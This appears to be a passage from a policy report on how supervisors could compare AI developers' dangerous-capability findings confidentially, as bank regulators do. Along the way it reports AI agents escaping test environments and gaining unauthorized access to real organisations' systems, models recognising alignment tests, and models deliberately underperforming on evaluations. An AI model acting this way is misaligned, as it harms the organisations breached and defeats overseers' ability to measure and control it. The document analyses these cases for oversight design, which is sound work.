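METR now works inside two rival companies, so it may come closer than anyone else outside government to seeing their findings side by side. But its two projects address different questions, so they do not amount to a horizontal review. At Anthropic, METR studied the speed of research, and at OpenAI it will study misbehavior in one training run. An evaluator could not use those two results to tell one company whether the other had crossed the same threshold.

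### The federal government's tests

A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give government officials access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not require a license.

In practice, the government has used stronger measures. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls (rules on supplying technology to foreigners) to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that developers now face something close to a licensing system, whatever the order says.

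Officials who test several developers' models could compare the results, as bank examiners do. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they do, or what result would lead them to block a release. The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework.

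Officials have good reasons to keep the test questions secret, and perhaps the scores, but much less reason to hide the procedure. The Federal Reserve has released its examiners' manuals without revealing any bank's rating. If the AI framework had comparable public documents, a developer could at least know whether officials would test its rivals with the same effort, and what officials could do about a dangerous result.

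Export controls are also a poor substitute for a supervisor's orders. They were designed to control who receives a technology, and they can block access to a model. But they probably would not let officials tell a US company to stop training a model on its own computers until it had better safeguards, as a pause rule would require.

### Reports that the law requires

State laws require developers to share some information with officials. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a major new model, a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks. They must also send, normally every three months, the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models.

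Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developer A's fourteen successful break-ins on practice networks would probably not count as an incident, because the definition mostly covers harm that has already happened, such as injuries after a company loses control of a model. It also includes some cases where a model deceives its developer outside a test.

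A's result might therefore first reach California in a regular summary. The summary does not have to explain the elicitation methods, and SB 53 does not let the office send examiners to repeat the test, so officials might not notice if B had tested its own model weakly.

The incident reports and risk summaries that the office receives are exempt from California's public records law, but the state may share incident reports with other parts of government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, the office must publish an annual account of incidents that combines the reports and removes names. Its staff could compare developers, but SB 53 does not require them to.

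Developers can remove trade secrets and security details from the documents that SB 53 makes them publish. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full versions for five years. Those versions would help an investigator later find out what a company had left out, but they would not help a rival decide whether to pause now.

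New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It also creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services, the state bank regulator that penalized Goldman Sachs over leaked Federal Reserve documents. The office will publish annual reports. Although the department employs bank examiners, the AI office will depend largely on what developers tell it.

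Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. An annual audit could uncover a weak test that a developer's own summary had hidden, but it could also come months too late, because a developer may release several models between audits.

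Christina Ho, a former member of the board that oversees US company auditors, told CNBC that auditors always face a conflict when their clients pay them. US law has made financial auditors more accountable, but AI auditors would need to test the AI systems as well as check whether the company followed its procedures. Ho thinks very few people can do this now.

The European Union's AI Act grants the legal powers closest to a bank supervisor's. Developers must notify the European Commission when a model qualifies as posing systemic risk, which the law presumes for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They must also evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers that signed the accompanying code of practice, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to send the Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each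 of these models.

The Commission can demand documents and, in some circumstances, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the source code. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict a model or have the developer withdraw it from the European market. It has been able to enforce these duties, including through fines, since August 2026.

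Officials and experts must protect the trade secrets they see. The Act appears to let them compare developers and publish general lessons that reveal no secrets, but it does not require either. So the AI Office could look at developers B and C because of a report from developer A, but A would have no right to know whether the Office had done so.

These powers are also strongest over models that developers offer in Europe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in development at OpenAI. A law aimed mainly at products may apply to such a model only late, even if officials would have good reason to stop it.

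### What developers tell one another

Developers already have a channel for sharing findings directly with each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.

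Sharing findings through the forum is probably most useful for vulnerabilities. If the same trick defeats the safeguards of several models, every company gains when the first one to discover it warns the others. Companies have more reason to hold back findings about new capabilities. Anthropic removed most of METR's key evidence to avoid speeding up other developers, so companies seem unlikely to share that kind of information freely with one another.

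The Frontier Model Forum also cannot make a member run a test. Banking had stronger self-policing before the United States had a central bank. As Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, the New York clearing house, a body through which banks settled payments, examined its members when rumors spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Expulsion hurt because banks needed the clearing house to do business, but AI developers can train and sell models without belonging to the forum.

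OpenAI's public disclosure of its agents' attacks led Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. No supervisor ordered the search, and Anthropic did not need OpenAI's private test methods to carry it out.

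This example is encouraging but may not be typical. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, so the incident would have been hard to keep quiet. Developer A's result on its practice networks would harm nobody outside the company, and A could keep it secret much longer. Anthropic also chose to search its records and publish what it found, whereas B and C might prefer not to search theirs.

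The table compares these arrangements with bank supervision.

| Arrangement | Can insist on access? | Who controls disclosure? | Compares firms? | Can order a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank supervision | Yes | The agency | Yes | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | No, the developer grants it | The evaluator publishes; the developer can redact | No joint review | No |
| US federal testing | Officially voluntary | Government has withheld details of the framework | Possible, but practice unclear | Not under the framework; export controls forced one withdrawal |
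| State laws | To required reports, not to models | Developers redact what they publish; officials hold other reports | Not required; California will publish anonymous totals | Mainly fines for breaking the law |
| EU AI Act | Yes, under set conditions | Officials, within limits on trade secrets | Allowed but not required | Yes, including withdrawal from the EU market |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | The members | Only from what members share | No |

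## How confidential comparison could serve AI threshold rules

No current arrangement would require officials to test developers B and C when developer A reports a dangerous result. A law could create that requirement by combining a horizontal review's confidential comparison with a stress test's common scenario. It would also need some steps that banking lacks.

### A procedure for one finding

Suppose the law sets a capability threshold for breaking into company networks and appoints a supervisor to enforce it. Suppose also that A's newest model crosses the threshold in A's own tests. The table shows what could happen next. The parts marked "new" were invented for this case and have no close precedent in bank supervision.

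| Step | What happens | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | A tells the supervisor within 72 hours and keeps the model away from outside users | Proposals for mandatory reporting; New York's deadline for incidents |
| 2. Check | Officials repeat the test at A's offices | Bank examinations |
| 3. Common test | Officials give A, B and C the same test, at once or on the next scheduled date | Stress tests and horizontal reviews; the duty to test rivals after one firm's report is new |
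| 4. Letters | Each developer receives its own result and nothing about the others | Horizontal reviews |
| 5. Orders | Officials publicly restrict every developer over the threshold | Prompt corrective action; putting all the orders on one day is new |
| 6. Register | Officials publish the date of each developer's last test and whether it is under restriction | New |
| 7. Release | Officials retest and lift the restriction once the safeguards work | The Wells Fargo asset cap |

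Developers' existing promises are too loose for the first step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that will "aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The assessment scored this commitment at 50 percent because of vague words like "may" and "aim to". *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, recommends that governments make capability reports mandatory and protect whistleblowers. A's engineers will usually know about a result that A has withheld, so protecting them may do more than threatening A.

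A has an obvious reason not to report, since its report leads to its own restriction. Officials can weaken that reason by issuing all the orders on one day, because A would have to secure the dangerous model immediately but could keep training until they had tested B and C. A's next model may get more dangerous during those weeks, but that risk seems worth accepting in order to learn about the first one.

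The supervisor needs deadlines too. Officials spent more than seven months drafting a memorandum for Silicon Valley Bank that never took effect. An AI supervisor might have 45 days after A's report to issue the orders. Publicly announcing a missed deadline would reveal that somebody had reported a finding, so the supervisor would have to tell an outside inspector or a legislative committee in confidence.

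The developers could not simply run the comparison themselves. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that companies that share safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law, and concludes that they need an intermediary. He thinks a central government regulator would be too slow, and prefers several private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees. Competing private bodies might well learn faster, but they would have to pool their results for anyone to compare A, B and C.

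### Mehta's warning system

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed a US government clearinghouse that would receive evidence of dangerous capabilities from "finders", such as developers, and pass the important reports to "defenders" who could respond.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) builds on this by adding a comparison between developers. Its proposed system would cover models that companies use internally, which are often their most capable and least regulated. In the United States, the Commerce Department's export control bureau would receive the reports, and the government's AI testing center, CAISI, would assess them. Groups of defenders would have plans ready for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models.

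The coordinator would also watch for what he calls cross-lab correlation signals. One would occur if the same kind of trick defeated two developers' safeguards within a reporting period, or if several developers crossed the same threshold at about the same time. No developer could see these patterns alone. But the signal depends on what the developers report. If B tests its model weakly, B has no crossing to report, and the coordinator learns of only one of the two dangerous models. Step 3 of the procedure above is meant to address this problem.

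The second half of Mehta's system adjusts each developer's safety requirements by three measures. One, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

Effective Compute-at-Risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

The first measure scores autonomy and reach from 0 to 1. The second counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and for those with better access. Under the illustrative weights, 100 hours with full access to a model's internals count as much as 500 hours by testers who can only send it questions. The third scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A developer with a worrying score would have to accept more audits, tighter network isolation or slower deployment.

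The compute measure would work badly as a threshold because Mehta scales autonomy against the most autonomous system in the industry so far. A model with 100 units of compute, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5 scores 40. If a rival then builds an agent twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the first model's autonomy falls to 0.4 and its score to 20, although its capabilities have not changed. A relative scale may be sensible for deciding where a supervisor should spend its time, but a rule about breaking into networks needs a fixed one.

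He is wary of relying on fixed thresholds because developers may hide progress or stop testing just short of a threshold. So his basic requirements follow recent trends, but crossing a threshold can tighten them immediately.

Mehta acknowledges four limits to the comparison with Basel III, the international bank capital rules. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so an auditor who finds a gap knows that something is wrong, but there is no matching figure to check a capability score against. Investors and trading partners constantly reprice a bank's risk, while no such market exists for the danger of an AI model. AI capabilities also advance over weeks to quarters, much faster than credit cycles, which take years. Finally, a central bank can lend to a failing bank, but nobody has a comparable remedy once a dangerous AI system has spread.

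He also raises the harshest objection himself, that ratios and tiers could make AI oversight look rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking. He proposes testing the measures in pilot exercises before anyone relies on them. That is a good answer for a voluntary pilot, but a binding pause rule would have to rely on its measurements from the start. The proposed host is also a problem, because neither the export control bureau nor CAISI can currently require such reports, and the government has directed CAISI toward standards and innovation.

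### Why officials need a common test

Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 50 percent on a set of practice break-ins. Developer A gives its model specialized tools and many attempts, and reports 55 percent. Developer B uses plain instructions and reports 40 percent. A supervisor who trusted these figures would restrict A but not B.

Officials then test both models with the same tasks and equally strong elicitation. A scores 56 percent and B 58. A's result has barely moved, but B's has risen by 18 points, and B turns out to have the slightly more capable model. Without the common test, the rule would have punished the developer that looked harder for danger and rewarded the one that didn't. The developers would learn from this quickly. (Banks with little capital already report lower risks than others on the same loans, as Plosser and Santos found.)

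Common tests cannot be identical in every detail, because different models respond to different tools. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a workable method. The evaluators first use a small set of tasks to choose the software that lets the model use tools and to correct spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set and check whether it cheated. A supervisor could fix the tasks, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the days its staff may spend on tuning, while letting staff choose the tools that suit each model.

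Officials also need their own tools. If they ran A's tools on B's model, B could record everything the model received and would soon have A's methods. Officials could instead study A's methods and build equally strong tools, although some of A's ideas would probably still reach B this way.

Banking offers a remedy for disputes over whose figure counts. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank that uses its own models cannot report risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. Mehta proposes a similar floor for his compute measure. For a capability threshold, the supervisor could count the higher of its own score and the developer's, so that B could never gain by testing badly.

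Small differences in scores mean little unless the test has many tasks. With 100 independent tasks, chance alone could move a score of 56 percent by about 10 points either way, so officials could not be confident that A was really above the 50 percent threshold. With 400 tasks, the margin falls to about 5 points and A is probably above the threshold, but officials still could not tell whether A or B was ahead. They don't need to know this to apply the rule, because both developers face the same restriction.

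### What B learns from being tested

B can learn something from a letter that never mentions A, because B knows why officials order extra tests. Suppose B thinks it 20 percent likely that a rival has crossed the threshold. Officials order a special test 90 percent of the time after a crossing, and 10 percent of the time for unrelated reasons when there has been no crossing.

In 100 such situations, a rival has crossed the threshold in 20, and officials test B in 18 of those. They also test B in 8 of the other 80. B estimates a 20 percent chance that a rival has crossed before any letter arrives. A letter raises that estimate to about 69 percent, because 18 of the 26 special tests follow a crossing. If no letter arrives, the estimate falls to about 3 percent, because only 2 of the 74 situations without a test involve a crossing.

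Officials could blur the signal by ordering more tests when nothing has happened.

| Chance of a special test when no rival has crossed | B's estimate after a test | B's estimate after no test | Special tests per 100 situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 3% | 26 |
| 50% | 31% | 5% | 58 |
| 90% | 20% | 20% | 90 |

Officials would have to test B almost all the time to hide the crossing completely. The subject of the test can also reveal information, so they would have to include biology and other dangers even when they only wanted to know about networks.

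B might respond to the letter by speeding up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind developed their technology less safely. A simplified game is weak evidence about companies, but a developer that believes it has lost the lead faces much the same temptation.

Tests on a fixed schedule would reveal nothing to B, since B would know it was due for a test anyway. The drawback is delay. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR, one evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

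With quarterly tests, officials might learn about B's model three and a half months after A's crossed the threshold, by which time the best models' time horizons would have almost doubled. With monthly tests, the longest wait would be about six weeks, and horizons would have grown by about a third. A horizontal review on the Federal Reserve's old timetable took around four and a half months, long enough for horizons to grow by a factor of 2.4. Deep investigations are also slow. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, in which horizons would have grown by about 60 percent at the same rate.

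These multipliers do not measure danger directly, and one doubling may matter far more than another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Monthly tests seem the best default, with special tests for the most urgent findings. If officials publish their orders, the leak from a special test matters less, even at 69 percent, because B would learn of the crossing within weeks anyway. The leak does the most harm when A's report was a false alarm, since B may then start racing against a rival who isn't ahead.

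### Why leaving out the names does not help

Officials might prefer to tell the developers how many of them had crossed the threshold without saying which. This could work with dozens of firms, but with only three, each developer can subtract its own result from the total and learn how many of the other two had crossed.

If officials announce that two of the three developers are over the line, and C knows it is below, C can infer that A and B have both crossed. Publishing the scores without names reveals even more. If the scores are 58, 56 and 31, A recognizes its own 56 and knows that its rivals have 58 and 31, and anyone who has used their products can probably guess which is which. Publishing only the average, about 48, hides little more, because A can work out that B and C have 89 points between them. Adding a fourth developer makes this a little harder, but the developers can also draw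 on what they know about each other's release dates, hiring and computing power.

A chart in METR's assessment of Anthropic used labels such as "Model 4" for unreleased models, and a reader soon used such clues to guess what they were. Within two days of the chart's publication, dprkay (2026) had posted guesses in *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, matching two of the labeled models to public ones by their dates and placing Model 4 in Anthropic's Mythos family because of its timing and high score. The guesses may be wrong, but an outsider made them from one chart, and a rival developer would know much more.

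Anonymity is therefore useful for advice about testing methods but not for results. Officials should assume that readers can tell which developer is behind any result published about a group of three or four developers, and should decide openly what to publish about each one.

### Whether A would pause for orders it cannot check

A may reasonably refuse to stop if it can't verify the restrictions on its rivals. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

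*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and uses game theory to explain the difficulty. In its model, each of two firms advances a technology until it decides to stop for good. Progress raises a firm's profits but also the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops too.

If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes beyond a certain point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and, now racing alone, will prefer to stop too. But if each firm learns of the other's stop only after a long delay, a firm that stops may wait too long for its rival to follow, and it can then be rational for both to race until disaster. With shorter delays, both eventually stop, and under certain conditions they go too far by an average distance that is at most proportional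 to the average delay.

Their later paper, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady speed. The firms can race, or they can "pace" themselves by keeping their capabilities level with safety. If both race from that level, their profits grow at a rate *α* − *β*, where *α* is what a firm gains from its own progress and *β* is what it loses from its rival's. If safety advances at a fraction *g* of racing speed, pacing gives them only *g* times that growth. Pacing together is better for both when

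*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

where *λ* is the effective yearly rate of disaster from racing. For example, if racing makes profits grow by 20 percent a year and safety advances half as fast, pacing costs each firm 10 points of growth, so it is worthwhile if racing carries a yearly disaster rate of at least 10 percent.

Even then, either firm might do better still by racing while the other paces. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when rivals see a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay, because the firm can build a larger lead before they respond. The theory assumes two firms that care only about profit, so it cannot predict what Anthropic or OpenAI would do. But it supports A's complaint, because a supervisor that kept everything secret would create this kind of delay.

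Public orders based on secret findings, like the Wells Fargo cap, address much of this complaint, provided that A learns of them quickly and knows that someone is checking whether B obeys. The register could therefore include the date of the last compliance check. Entries such as "tested June 3, no restriction" would also let readers distinguish a test that led to no restriction from the absence of any reported test.

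Issuing the orders on one day solves another problem described in *Racing to Ruin*, because the law stops A and B together and neither has to go first. Faster news can give a firm more reason to wait for its rival to stop, since it will soon know whether the rival really has. When the firms trust each other only moderately, a small increase in transparency can therefore make an early stop harder, even though a large increase makes it easier.

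A would still have to trust the supervisor, whose officials might be slow or might favor B. An outside inspector who could read every test result would help, and so would a rule that officials explain every gap in the register. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a good principle for such gaps. Secrecy may cover a record's contents but never its existence, and anyone who withholds something must say why and for how long.

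An order against B reveals that its model succeeds in at least half of the practice break-ins, though not that it scored 58. By checking the register, readers can also work out roughly when B crossed the threshold. Criminals learn from the order whose model to steal. Officials could hide a little more by announcing only that B had crossed one of several thresholds, but then network defenders would not know what to prepare for. The warning is probably worth more than the secrecy for cyberattacks, but it may not be for biological weapons, because defenses against them take much longer to build.

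### Which reasons for secrecy carry over

Of the reasons for keeping bank supervision confidential, protecting commercial information applies best to AI, and it matters even more there than in banking. A bank that learns of a competitor's bad loans may win some customers, but a developer that learns how a competitor got a dangerous result may soon have a dangerous model of its own, so the leak harms the public as well as the competitor. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind for redacting most of METR's best evidence.

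AI also has a reason for confidentiality that banking lacks, because a good method for drawing out a system's dangerous capabilities is partly a set of instructions for misuse. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts some work on testing for dangerous capabilities among the areas where rivals share an interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. This supports the procedure's approach of giving everyone the same tasks and threshold while the officials keep the methods to themselves.

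The need for candor applies in part. Once the law requires A to report its score, secrecy isn't needed to persuade it, but A's engineers will still be franker about their doubts if the public can't read them. Early criticism also deserves some protection, so a developer at 47 percent should get a private warning. A public one would reveal how close its model was before any rule applied. The fear of bank runs does not apply to AI developers.

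Confidentiality is harder to maintain when AI companies sell shares. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that in early November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" one of its own capability thresholds. If investors are entitled to such news, officials cannot treat the same fact as secret. An AI law should say whether disclosure to investors or confidentiality takes priority, because US banking agencies still have not settled that question for banks.

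### When nobody is sure of the measurement

It can be hard to tell whether a developer has crossed a threshold like the one in Anthropic's filing. Cotra explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when it sees, or expects to see, its models' capabilities advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

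METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had crossed it by November. So informed people who accepted the same definition still disagreed about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

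A supervisor would at least have read the private version, including the doubts left out of the public one, but would need a rule for acting on them. The law could treat a threshold as crossed whenever officials cannot rule that out, which is safer but would sometimes stop a harmless model. Or it could set the threshold lower and use the best estimate. Either rule is better than leaving officials to argue about a figure of 1.97 while the model improves.

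A test can also measure a trend more reliably than a level, and a threshold depends on the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different methods changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that one kind of error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the current pace, that is more than four months of progress. METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. Such an error affects every developer's score in much the same way, so it distorts a comparison of A and B less than a judgment about whether either is over the threshold.

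Even a precise score may measure the wrong thing. *The Closing Window* notes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, which makes it hard to turn a result into a level of risk. A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which recent models were increasingly able to tell 19 alignment tests (of whether models behave as intended) from 36 capability tests, often because something in the environment looked fake. Mehta cites evidence that some models can deliberately do badly on tests they recognize. Officials would therefore need to examine a model's internals and its real work at the company as well as its score.

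### When the government misuses the findings

A supervisor that knows which model is best at breaking into networks also knows which one a spy agency would most want. Mehta writes that a government could abuse its position by using safety reports to monitor companies' capabilities for other purposes, forcing developers to work with intelligence services, demanding hidden access to their models, or punishing a company that had fallen out of political favor. Bank examiners can also abuse their power, but the loan files they review are not useful as weapons.

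He proposes that the law restrict what officials may use the reports for, punish other uses, and keep models, customers' data and trade secrets out of the reports. An oversight board would include developers and civil society groups, and publish who had looked at the data. Courts could review important decisions, and the system would lapse unless the legislature renewed it.

Secrecy would hide a breach of these protections. If officials passed A's result to an intelligence agency, A might never find out. The best protection is to limit what officials could misuse, for example by keeping the models and elicitation methods at the developers' offices. Public orders also help, because a government that restricted A for political reasons would have to do so openly. A could then ask a judge to privately compare its score with B's.

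Mehta also warns that a later government could inherit a reporting system that companies had joined voluntarily and make it compulsory for worse purposes. This is a good reason to write the limits into the first version, but a weaker reason to have no system, since governments can already put heavy pressure on developers without one, as Anthropic's forced withdrawal of two models showed.

### Developers in other countries

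A US supervisor could order A, B and C to stop, but it could not send examiners to a developer in China. If that developer is close behind, A's objection applies as strongly as before. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each country, like each company, can slow only itself.

Mehta models his answer on the Basel Committee, which sets standards that each country enforces through its own supervisors. Countries would use the same reporting format and accept one another's findings, and export controls would discourage companies from moving to places without rules. He thinks agreement between the United States, the European Union and one other major power would help a great deal. However, a country that stays out of an AI pause might gain the lead, whereas a country that joins late in banking mostly risks its own banks first.

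Rivals sometimes agree to inspections, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for their missile sites under a 1987 agreement. But missiles are large and change slowly, whereas a developer can alter or copy a model in hours. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause agreement between two rivals to test whether its terms can make both sides want to keep it. It cites earlier work on nuclear verification, which stressed that AI inspectors must detect violations quickly and update their rules as the technology changes. Two governments might accept a common test more easily than full inspections because each could run it at home, but each would have to believe the other's score.

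A US supervisor could test some foreign models without any foreign government's help, because some developers publish their models for anyone to run. METR has measured several Chinese ones, including models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. The supervisor could put every published foreign model through its common test and tell A, B and C how far behind the best one was. The test would not cover models that foreign developers had kept private, so the true gap might be smaller. But if the best published model scored 20 percent when the threshold was 50, A would have some reason to think it could stop for a few months without a foreign developer overtaking it.
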